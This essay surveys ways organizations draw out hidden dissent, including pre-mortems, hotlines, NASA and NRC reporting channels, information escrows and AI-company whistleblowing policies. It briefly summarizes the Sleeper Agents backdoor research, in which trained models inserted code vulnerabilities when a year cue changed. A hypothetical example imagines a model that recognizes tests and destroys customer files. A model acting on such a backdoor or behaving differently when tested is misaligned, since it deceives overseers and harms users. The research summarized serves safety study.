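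Nemeth's scripted experiment could not test this reply, because none of the people arguing had a real doubt to hide. It compared an assigned dissenter with a sincere one who had already decided to speak. In a company, the sincere dissenter may stay silent, so it is fairer to compare an assigned dissenter with no dissenter. Schwenk's meta-analysis is closer to that comparison, and it found that devil's advocacy helped.

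A facilitator could also collect doubts anonymously and read them out. Before the Meeting's *conviction by proxy* argues that a group should take such a doubt more seriously than a staged objection because somebody in the room holds it. This is plausible, but it depends on the newsletter's stated assumption that groups get defensive about a devil's advocate because the advocate is insincere. As with other anonymous reports, though, listeners can't judge how much the writer knows or ask a follow-up question.

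### Permanent dissenters in Israel and at Anthropic

Some organizations make dissent a permanent job. Israel's military intelligence service set up a review unit for this purpose after Egypt and Syria took it by surprise in October 1973. The service had been convinced that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote two memos in the days before the attack arguing that an Egyptian exercise was cover for an invasion. His superior did not pass them on.

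Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's analysis division, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its officers criticize the analysts' reports and write papers that argue for different conclusions. The papers go straight to the head of military intelligence and the country's main decision-makers. Kuperwasser emphasizes that the officers are experienced and the analysts respect them. The officers' experience and direct access to decision-makers address weaknesses of the laboratory devil's advocate, who is usually a student with no special knowledge and no way to bypass the chair of the meeting.

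It is very hard to tell how well the unit works. The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 surprised the service again, so having such a unit is not enough to prevent a disaster. But one disaster in fifty years is too little evidence to judge how many smaller errors the unit corrected, and the relevant papers are mostly secret. Another problem is that if the unit's officers argue against almost every conclusion, readers learn to expect an objection and cannot easily recognize the one that matters. Analysts with real disagreements can write their own dissenting memos, which should carry more information because nobody is required to write them.

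Anthropic has had an Alignment Stress-Testing team since at least January 2024, when Evan Hubinger announced it. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The team looks for ways Anthropic's alignment methods, and its tests of whether they worked, could fail.

In its first large project, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the team and its collaborators trained models to misbehave when a certain cue appeared in their instructions. One model wrote secure code if the instructions gave the year as 2023 but inserted weaknesses if they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Researchers had long suspected that a model could behave well in training and badly later, but they could offer only arguments until the team produced a working example that sceptics could examine. In this way, an assigned dissenter with a budget and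 computing power can produce evidence for a concern that would otherwise be hard to justify.

In 2025 the team also reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic published the review along with the report. Outsiders can therefore read some of the team's disagreements, but they can't tell whether the team has ever delayed a release. Anthropic has not published an evaluation of the team's effect.

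Hubinger has publicly warned about extinction, so there is little doubt that he believes in the danger he is paid to look for. In Nemeth's terms, he is an assigned dissenter who is known to agree with the assigned position. In her experiment, this kind of dissenter was still less effective than an authentic one, though that result may not carry over to a team that presents experimental results. A more important limit is that the team tests technical claims about models, so an employee who suspects a manager of misleading the board would need to go elsewhere.

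### How a pre-mortem works

A pre-mortem asks everyone for criticism, so nobody has to be the dissenter. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it and made it widely known. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the basic steps, and EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide by contractors at American nuclear sites, adds practical detail:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan, early enough to change it. EFCOG suggests adding experienced people from outside the project.
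2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Nobody debates whether it will.
3. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, in silence and alone. Klein allows a few minutes for this and EFCOG up to twenty.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group goes round until it has recorded them all.
5. The group works out what to do about each reason. In EFCOG's version, members can then vote for the three that worry them most.
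6. The project manager uses the list to revise the plan.

Several of these steps address problems from earlier experiments. Silent writing lets the only person who knows a fact record it before the group discusses what everyone knows. Reading out one reason at a time stops the most talkative member from taking over. The announced failure suspends the unspoken rule that employees need solid data before speaking up, because they only have to explain an imaginary event, not predict it.

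Suppose that eight people at an AI company plan to release a new model in March. Their leader tells them that it is now September, and that the company withdrew the model in June after it destroyed customers' files. An engineer has noticed that the file of safety results looks short. She writes, "The safety report left out some of the test runs." Her colleagues write other reasons, and the group agrees on a check for each:

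| Reason for the failure | Check before the launch |
|---|---|
| The safety report left out some of the test runs | Compare the results file with the schedule of runs |
| We tested an earlier version than the one we released | Compare the version numbers |
| The model behaved well because it recognized the tests | Repeat some tests disguised as a customer's ordinary work |
| The only person who could stop the launch was on leave | Name a deputy with the same authority |

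The schedule lists 240 runs, but the file contains only 212. A computer may have crashed during the other 28, or somebody may have deleted them. The team repeats all 28, and the model destroys files in seven of them, compared with two of the 212 recorded runs. The launch now has to wait, whatever caused the gap, and the team found this out without anyone making an accusation.

Someone other than the person who ran the original tests should do the check. At FTX, the executive who said the problem with Alameda's special treatment had been solved was himself part of the fraud. The team should also decide in advance what result would stop the launch, because a group that has promised a release date can otherwise find a harmless explanation for almost any number.

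The exercise gives the engineer only limited protection. In Klein's version, she reads her own reason aloud, and a colleague who deleted the results would immediately know what she meant. A facilitator could instead collect typed lists and read them aloud, but if only two people have opened the file, even an unsigned reason points to one of them.

Klein gives an example in which a pre-mortem brought out something people had kept to themselves. A team was preparing software to help the military plan air campaigns. One member, who had said nothing during a long opening meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that the program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster method but had been reluctant to mention it. The story illustrates how the exercise should work, but it comes from the method's inventor, who had no reason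 to collect sessions in which people still held back.

Managers may also worry about keeping a written record of a pre-mortem. Miller and Rosenblum (2017, Atlantic Council) warned that news of a government pre-mortem could leak and weaken support for a strategy. They had therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. An AI company that expects lawsuits has a similar motive to avoid written records. But without a record, nobody can later check whether the team followed up on the reasons it gave for possible failure, and a manager can more easily forget an inconvenient one.

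### The "30% more reasons" claim

Klein supports the pre-mortem with a 1989 experiment, which he says showed that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". EFCOG repeats this as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. Many guides to pre-mortems give some version of the figure.

The experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in *Back to the Future* (1989), supports a narrower claim. They asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or uncertain. Placing an event in the past made little difference, but when it was certain, people gave longer explanations, with a larger share of specific incidents rather than general conditions. A second experiment suggested that certainty changed the kind of explanation people looked for, not just how long they spent on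 it.

Collins, in *The premortem*, checked Klein's description against the original and found that the 30% increase was in the number of reasons. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their work does not support the word "correctly". A team that would have thought of ten reasons might now think of thirteen, but the extra three could be trivial.

The original result gives leaders a reason to present the failure as a fact instead of asking what might go wrong. McDermott (2023), who teaches the method at the research organization MITRE, suggests telling the team that a reliable crystal ball has shown the failure but not the cause, so that the team treats the failure as certain. The experiment gives less reason to spend time describing the imaginary future in detail.

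### Trials of the pre-mortem

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later tested the whole exercise. They gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned them to five conditions. According to Collins, a pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. After the students thought of solutions, their confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem condition.

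Nobody carried out the plan, so it is difficult to say whether it was bad enough to justify the lower confidence, or whether the solutions would have worked well enough to justify the recovery. Schneier's *Imagining Threats* discusses Magne Jørgensen's finding, from his work on software projects, that more risk analysis can make people more optimistic and more confident. So a team that has just written a remedy beside each of thirty risks may feel safer than it is.

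*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also measured confidence. In the first experiment, 53 students saw a plan that gave everyone at a university five days to change their email password after a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, and the effect was large (d = 0.81, about four-fifths of a standard deviation). In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, but such a small sample could easily miss a moderate difference.

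The most relevant trial for a technical company is Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel that did not know which method each team had used scored each risk for plausibility and creativity. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and suggested better changes to the plan.

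The torpedo plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. The pre-mortem teams were more likely to identify the serious problems that the original planners had missed, which is much better evidence than a count of ideas. But the trial had only about twenty teams and one scenario, and the participants' careers and bonuses didn't depend on the torpedo.

*Premortem light* reports a field trial in which teams drawn from 52 Army cadets did six timed exercises, using a short pre-mortem for half of the exercises and their usual planning method for the rest. In the trial, teams using the pre-mortem made better plans and fewer errors, and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, without taking longer overall. The cadets could see within minutes whether a plan had worked, whereas a company that releases an AI model may wait months to find out.

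*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), the largest study, is less encouraging. It reports three preregistered experiments and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding. But they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

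These participants were thinking alone about their own performance, and a colleague in a team might challenge a convenient excuse. But a launch team might still blame the imagined disaster on a hostile journalist or a careless customer. A leader could ask everyone to include at least one of the team's own decisions among the causes. Gandhi and colleagues did not test this remedy, but it would address the bias they found.

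The best record of routine pre-mortem use comes from EFCOG, which reviewed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. Each took about three hours, and participants identified 1,232 risks in total, an average of 32 per pre-mortem. In projects that went on to compile a formal risk register, 313 of the 425 registered risks (74%) came from the pre-mortem, and the rest came from a later activity-by-activity review.

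The 74% is less impressive than it sounds, because the pre-mortem always came first and so got credit for every obvious risk. If the teams had started with the systematic review, it might have found most of the same ones. The remaining 26% is more informative, because the pre-mortem missed those risks and the systematic review found them. About the same proportion of them were serious as on the pre-mortem's own list, so a company should not drop its checklist of required tests because it has held a pre-mortem.

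### Dissent from an AI system

An AI system can now play devil's advocate at little expense, and it has no career to risk. Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin (2024) tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, with groups making decisions with advice from a separate AI model. In some groups a chatbot argued against the model's advice, and in others it argued against the majority's opinion. Groups whose chatbot challenged the advice showed signs of being better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The chatbot usually did not make the task feel much harder.

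A chatbot assigned to dissent has the same weakness as other assigned dissenters, perhaps in a stronger form. Everyone knows it was told to object, and it can raise only general problems unless it has access to the relevant files. With access, it could compare the schedule of test runs with the results, which would be more useful than an argument. But staff may then worry about what else it reads, especially after reports that OpenAI used a version of ChatGPT to look for leakers.

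Lee and colleagues' *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a different arrangement, in which group members who disagree with the majority privately tell an AI system, and the system presents their view as its own devil's advocacy. This conveys a real doubt while keeping the dissenter anonymous, but the group may dismiss a sincere warning as a routine objection because it comes from a speaker whose job is to disagree. If Nemeth is right about why role-play has less effect, the system should announce that a member of the group actually holds the view.

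### Testing whether a secret comes out

Nearly all of these studies measured ideas, confidence or the quality of a plan, often among students who had just met. The participants had no dangerous secret to reveal and could not have lost a job for speaking up. The hidden-profile experiments come closest, because someone holds a decisive fact, but that person has no reason to withhold it. No published trial appears to have tested a pre-mortem with participants who held a private fact and stood to lose something by revealing it.

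Such a trial would be feasible. Researchers could ask teams of five to decide whether to launch a product, and privately show one member of each team that a key test was unreliable. Revealing this would embarrass a teammate and cost the team a bonus. Half of the teams would hold an ordinary review and half a pre-mortem. The researchers would record whether that member revealed the fact, whether the others believed it, and whether they stopped the launch. In some teams, the private fact should look alarming but have an innocent explanation, so that the researchers could also count false alarms.

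If the fact came out in 30% of ordinary reviews and 50% of pre-mortems, the experiment would need about 93 teams doing each kind of review to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than 900 people, about nine times as many as took part in the torpedo trial.

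## What the records of anonymous and protected reporting show

Companies and government agencies have collected warnings from staff for decades. Their records show how many people came forward, how often investigators confirmed their reports and, in a few places, what happened to them afterwards. The records leave out people who said nothing.

### Company hotlines

Publicly traded American companies must provide an internal way to report wrongdoing. Many buy a phone line and a web form from NAVEX, which supplied more than half of the Fortune 500 according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from over 1,000 of these companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

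Companies with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits, though they should have had more if the number of reports mainly reflected the amount of misconduct. This suggests that companies differ more in how willing their staff are to use the hotline than in how much there is to report. A director who sees very few reports therefore has little reason to feel reassured.

U4, an anti-corruption research centre, cites the result as evidence that hotlines benefit the employer, but the data don't support so strong a claim. A well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer rules, so good management could explain the whole pattern. According to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*, the law required all of these companies to have a system, so the result compares companies that received more reports with those that received fewer, not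 companies with and without hotlines. A company with many sites could learn more by promoting its hotline at a randomly chosen half of them and then comparing legal claims between the two halves.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases, described by investigators, in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audits and 13% for reviews by managers. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied most of the rest. Organizations with a formal reporting system had a median loss of $100,000 and caught the fraud after 11 months, while those without one lost $150,000 and took 17 months.

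These percentages cover only detected frauds, and organizations with hotlines may also have better accountants. Tips tend to come late. Frauds exposed by a tip had typically lasted a year, compared with six or seven months for those caught by surveillance or automated monitoring. This may be partly because software catches the simpler frauds.

Few hotline reports concern hidden dangers. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. Only 0.69% were about product quality or safety, while more than a third were about personnel matters or rude behaviour. The typical organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees. At those rates, a company with 5,000 employees would receive a report about product quality or safety roughly once every two years.

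### Are anonymous reports less accurate?

In the typical organization in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators confirmed 34% of the anonymous reports at least in part, compared with 50% of the named ones. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in making anonymous reports look useful, but the lower rate for anonymous reports runs against that interest.

The true gap may be wider, because NAVEX leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports probably end this way more often, since investigators can question the sender only if the sender logs back in. In the typical organization, senders did so for 31% of anonymous reports. If investigators abandoned 30 of 100 anonymous reports and 10 of 100 named ones, then at NAVEX's confirmation rates they would confirm 24 of the anonymous reports and 45 of the named ones.

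Part of the gap, however, comes from what people choose to report anonymously:

| Subject of the report | Share that were anonymous | Share that investigators confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

Unlike a leaked file, a manager's reason for passing over an employee usually leaves no trace, so people who report discrimination would have trouble proving it even if they signed their reports. The method of reporting matters too. Web reports were anonymous more often than phone reports (71% against 50%), yet investigators confirmed a larger share of them (39% against 33%).

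An unconfirmed report may still be true. NAVEX's definition covers reports that "prove to be inaccurate", but an investigator who finds no proof that anyone deleted test results may well close the case under the same label. Concerns that are hard to justify will get that label more often than they should, given how accurate they are. Even if a report has only a one-in-three chance of being right, that is far above the 5% at which a discreet check of the logs became worthwhile in the earlier example.

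Neither data set can show how many anonymous senders would have stayed silent if they had been required to give their names. ACFE found that only 14% of its tips were anonymous, but it counted only tips that exposed a fraud, and many of those were conversations with a supervisor. Whether anonymity is worth having depends on how many senders would have stayed silent without it. At NAVEX's typical rates, a company with 100 reports would confirm about 22 of its 45 named reports and 19 of its 55 anonymous ones. If the company abolished anonymity and then confirmed half of all reports, at least 37 of the 55 anonymous senders would have to give their names for it to confirm as many reports as before.

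### How pilots report their own mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so a pilot who has made a dangerous mistake has good reason not to tell it. In 1975 the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to collect such reports instead. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure:

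1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report. One strip of the form contains the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA's staff look for crimes and accidents. They forward those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. If any other report is unclear, they can use the strip to contact the sender.
4. They stamp the strip with the time and return it to the sender. They keep no copy.
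5. They delete everything that could identify the sender or anyone else in the report. Urgent hazards then go to the FAA without names.

The returned strip also protects the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as a controller, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within ten days of the mistake or of becoming aware of it, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. The FAA also does not use the reports themselves as evidence against anyone, except those about crimes or accidents.

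This system is confidential rather than anonymous. NASA briefly knows who sent each report, so it can ask follow-up questions, which a company often cannot do with an anonymous employee. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The waiver also gives pilots a stronger reason to report than secrecy could. Secrecy can at best remove the personal risk of reporting, whereas the waiver makes a pilot who reports an honest mistake safer than one who keeps quiet.

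The same incentive would do less for someone who suspects a colleague. An engineer who accidentally tested the wrong version of a model might welcome a waiver, but one who thinks her manager deleted the results has broken no rule and needs protection from the manager. NASA also removes the identities of people and companies from reports (NASA, 2021), which limits which reports analysts can connect. If five crews describe the same confusing runway sign, an analyst can connect their reports, but five complaints about one reckless captain would look like complaints about five different captains.

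NASA set up a separate system for safety concerns about its own work in 1987, after the Challenger disaster. *Stifling Dissent*, a review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes how people mail their concerns to a contractor, who removes identifying details before NASA's safety officials see them. Investigators may not try to identify the sender, and must withdraw from the case if they learn who it is by accident. The system had received at least 808 reports by 2020, or about 25 a year.

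The NASA Safety Reporting System already existed when Rodney Rocha decided not to send his email about Columbia in 2003. It took reports by post, which suited his problem poorly because the shuttle was due back within about two weeks. Hiding his name would also have achieved little, since his managers already knew he wanted photographs.

### Signed dissent in two government agencies

Some channels protect people who disagree openly. The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. POGO compared the two:

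| | State Department | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who considers the objection | The Secretary of State's policy planning staff | A panel, normally of at least three, including one person from a list the dissenter can suggest |
| What the dissenter receives | A reply, usually within 60 days | A decision on the merits, which staff can appeal |
| Who can read it later | The department can keep it secret for 25 years | The public, if the dissenter asks and managers agree |
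| Typical use | 5 to 10 messages a year | About 3 cases a year from 2010 to 2018 |

Diplomats have seldom used the Dissent Channel. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* reports just over 200 messages between 1971 and 1995. Some dissents have succeeded. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes argued that overlapping responsibilities were hampering American policy in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the department's leaders reconsidered their approach. But Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, remembers no formal reply. Long afterwards, he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". His readers apparently believed at least part of the warning but did not act on it.

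Under the rules in a 1998 text of the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, anyone who punishes a dissenter or reveals a dissenter's identity without authorization is subject to discipline. Enforcement has been weaker. In 1995 the department's inspector general confirmed that the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, had retaliated against two subordinates who used the channel to oppose one of her decisions. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job.

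Dissenting in large numbers may protect people better than rules do. In 2017 more than 1,000 employees signed a Dissent Channel memo against President Trump's first travel ban. After it leaked, the White House press secretary said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". The memo's main author told POGO she had never felt retaliated against, though she believed one other person had been.

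The NRC's process is better at countering the belief that objecting is futile, because managers must reach a decision on the objection. In 2019 the agency clarified its policies on reactor fuel after an employee appealed the initial rejection of his objection, and its executive director thanked him for his critical thinking. The process has done much less to reduce fear. All respondents to a 2016 survey of people who had used it reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. In an earlier survey, 25% of staff who had filed formal objections said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding (Government Executive, 2014).

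These surveys record what a small group of dissenters believed, and someone whose objection fails may mistake an ordinary setback for retaliation. But the NRC's inspector general substantiated several claims that staff had received poor performance reviews after objecting. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes a 100-page internal study of reprisals by Renee Pedersen, who had managed the agency's dissent programs for years and wrote it shortly before retiring in 2018. Congress later required the agency to report on what it had done in response.

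Low use is harder to interpret. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites surveys that found only 15% of NRC staff would raise a safety concern through the formal process. Some former officials told POGO that people may not need a formal channel because they can disagree informally. That could be true of many of the other 85%, but in a 2015 survey, 20% of staff did not believe they could raise concerns by any route without fear of retaliation.

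The NRC also lets a dissenter work through a surrogate, who passes messages between the dissenter and the panel. Like NASA's identity strip, this hides the dissenter's name from the decision-makers but lets them ask questions. In a small specialty, though, the technical argument alone may identify its author.

In March 2026 the agency shortened its review deadlines. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the target for reviews of settled positions is now 11 to 21 business days, down from 135. For objections to decisions still under review, the target is 11 to 15 days, down from the usual 59. Reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish, and the agency will use a screening tool to direct more effort to the issues that matter most for safety.

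Faster answers make a process more useful, especially when a decision cannot wait. The screening is riskier for hard-to-justify concerns, because the dissenter and the agency may disagree about the very thing the tool is supposed to measure. Columbia's managers would probably have given the foam strike a low score. A screener could reduce this risk by asking how bad the outcome would be if the dissenter were right, separately from how likely that seems.

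### Releasing a report only when another matches it

None of these channels helps a witness who would speak only if somebody else did. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes that the witness give a sealed report to an independent agent, who holds it until another person deposits a report about the same individual and then forwards both. Until then, neither the accused nor the employer learns that the first report exists.

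An escrow works only if it attracts more people than an ordinary channel. Suppose that each witness has a 10% chance of reporting openly but a 40% chance of depositing a sealed report, and that they decide independently:

| Witnesses | Chance of at least one open report | Chance that the escrow releases a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 35% |
| 5 | 41% | 66% |

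The escrow is more likely to produce a warning when there are three or more witnesses, and the employer then receives two reports at once, which are harder to dismiss. It produces nothing if there is only one witness, so an engineer who alone has seen the gap in a test log would do better to ask someone to check it. If she deposits a report instead, she may feel that she has done her duty even though nobody will ever read it. The agent could reduce this danger by asking her, after a month without a match, whether she wants to release the report on its own.

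Matching reports is difficult when the evidence is weak. If one employee noticed that a test ended early and another saw a manager dodge a question, an agent looking for two accounts of the same incident would never connect their reports. Matching by person or project would work better, but could link unrelated grievances. Two reports may also share a source, as Sutskever's and Murati's would have, so the form should separate first-hand observations from hearsay.

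Sealed reports could also help researchers, because people write them before they know the outcome. If the agent kept the unmatched reports, researchers could eventually count the false alarms among them.

### Hiding each answer behind a coin flip

Randomized response, a survey method that statisticians developed in the 1960s, lets an employer estimate how common a concern is without learning who has it. Each employee privately flips a coin before answering a question such as "Do you believe that someone here has concealed a failed safety test?" Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody else sees the coin, so a "yes" does not reveal what the employee believes.

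If 200 employees take part, about 100 should say "yes" because of the coin. Suppose that 112 say "yes" in total. The extra 12 must then come from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, so an estimated 12% of staff hold the concern. In general, if a share y of all answers is "yes", the estimate is

p = 2y − 1 = 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12

A "yes" reveals little about the person who gave it. For a manager who already knew the overall rate, it raises the chance that the employee holds the concern from 12% to 0.12/0.56, or about 21%.

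The price of this protection is noise, because the number of heads varies by chance. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the truth, is

2 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. A rough 95% range therefore runs from zero to 26%, so the survey cannot even establish that anyone holds the concern. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been 2.3 points. To be as precise, the coin-flip survey would need about nine times as many people.

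The method is almost useless for rare concerns. If four of the 200 employees knew about a concealed test, the expected number of "yes" answers would rise from 100 to 102, far too small a change to notice. Estimating a 2% rate with a standard error of one point would require surveying about 10,000 people, more than many companies employ.

If people roll a die instead of flipping a coin, and say "yes" automatically only on a six, the standard error in this example falls to under 4 points. But a "yes" then implies a 45% chance that the person holds the concern, and a nervous employee may no longer feel safe.

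Employees also have to follow the instructions. Someone who is supposed to answer "yes" because her coin landed heads may still answer "no" to avoid appearing disloyal. If only ten of the 100 people with heads did this, the number of "yes" answers would drop from 112 to 102 and the estimate from 12% to 2%. An employer could include a second question with a known answer, such as whether the person was born in the first half of the year, to check whether people are following the instructions.

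The method suits large organizations and fairly common worries. An estimate that 30% of 2,000 employees share a worry would be informative, and publishing it could show those employees that they are not alone, but it would not identify which test to check.

### The case against anonymity

Investigators often can't reach an anonymous sender to ask for details. A message such as "The safety results are incomplete" is of little use if nobody can ask which results. An employer can reduce this problem with a form that asks for dates, file names and what the sender saw, or with a system that lets the sender return to answer questions. The identity strip and the surrogate reduce it further, but only for people who trust the intermediary.

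Anonymity also makes it less risky to file a malicious report. The hotline figures cannot show how common malicious reports are, because these and honest mistakes both count as unsubstantiated. Checking a report discreetly at first limits the damage a malicious one can do.

In a small team, the details in an anonymous report can identify its sender, as can happen in a pre-mortem. Leaving them out would protect the sender but make the report harder to check. The recipient could more safely order a routine comparison of several teams' results files with their schedules, which would not reveal what prompted it.

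A more general objection is that staff will take an anonymous channel as a sign that speaking openly is unsafe. Leaders may draw the same conclusion when anonymous reports increase, or may use the channel as an excuse not to make meetings safer. Gregory Keating of the law firm Littler links continued growth in anonymous reporting to job insecurity and fear of retaliation, and expects the growth to continue unless companies improve their programs. If fear is driving the growth, removing the channel would hide that fear without reducing it.

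Open conversation does seem to produce better reports when people are willing to have it. NAVEX's figures include concerns raised outside a company's phone line and web form, generally in person. Investigators confirmed 60% of these concerns, and only 3% were anonymous. But people probably choose to speak in person when they have good evidence and a manager they trust. An employee with only a vague suspicion about their manager would not become more credible by raising it in person.

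## Reporting channels at AI companies and the laws behind them

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company sees another team's results from testing whether new models would help someone make a biological weapon. The last three models each gave a few dangerous answers, but the newest gave none, and nobody will say why. She thinks there is perhaps a 10% chance that someone has hidden bad results, but she has no document to show and does not work on the tests herself. Her employer's policy and the law where she works determine what she can safely do next.

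### The campaign to publish the policies

In October 2024, a few months after the row over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025, AIWI started a campaign for other companies to do the same, backed by more than 35 organizations and individuals. They asked for the policies themselves and for regular figures on how well they worked, such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints. *Call on AI Companies* argues that such policies contain procedures, not trade secrets, and that firms such as Tata Steel and the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs.

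One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name it in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* because he was still trying to work with it. Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it was the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. But a California law requiring large AI companies to have a reporting process, though not to publish it, was due to take effect two weeks later.

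Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies in January 2026. None of the five companies publishes regular figures on what happens to reports. Anthropic came closest by informally sharing some usage data in a review with METR.

### What the companies offer

On January 12, OpenAI (2026) replaced its original three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* with a 13-page version. Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company can use it. The policy treats misconduct separately from "AI Safety Concerns", which include any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society. The engineer's suspicion would qualify, since one of the examples is "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) She wouldn't need proof, because good faith requires only a reasonable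 belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention.

OpenAI encourages staff to discuss safety concerns with colleagues first. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that Compliance manages. OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify an anonymous sender, and it can send the sender further questions through the hotline.

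The next step depends on how OpenAI classifies her report. If OpenAI treats it as misconduct, an investigator collects documents and interviews people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days and provide an update within 30 days. A safety concern gets a review with no stated deadline. OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation. Compliance and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

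This review suits an open disagreement about whether a model is safe enough, but it could easily miss hidden results. The right people may have approved the model after reading a report that looked complete, and nobody would discover the omission without comparing the report with the raw logs. The engineer might do better to report a possible intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies, which counts as misconduct. But OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, advises companies to take even vague complaints seriously, because one legitimate concern in an otherwise baseless complaint can cause legal trouble if nobody investigates it properly.

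OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone. Its definition reasonably excludes "honest feedback or performance management", but a vindictive manager could describe a bad review that way. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, investigators confirmed that some staff had received poor reviews after objecting.

AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy. It found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier company (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. AIWI still found no way to appeal, and could not tell how independent Compliance was from the company's lawyers and executives.

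Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Employees and board members can report anonymously through a system from NAVEX, and research partners apparently can too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president instead. The officer also oversees the scaling policy, so a report of unsound tests could reflect badly on his work even if it did not accuse him.

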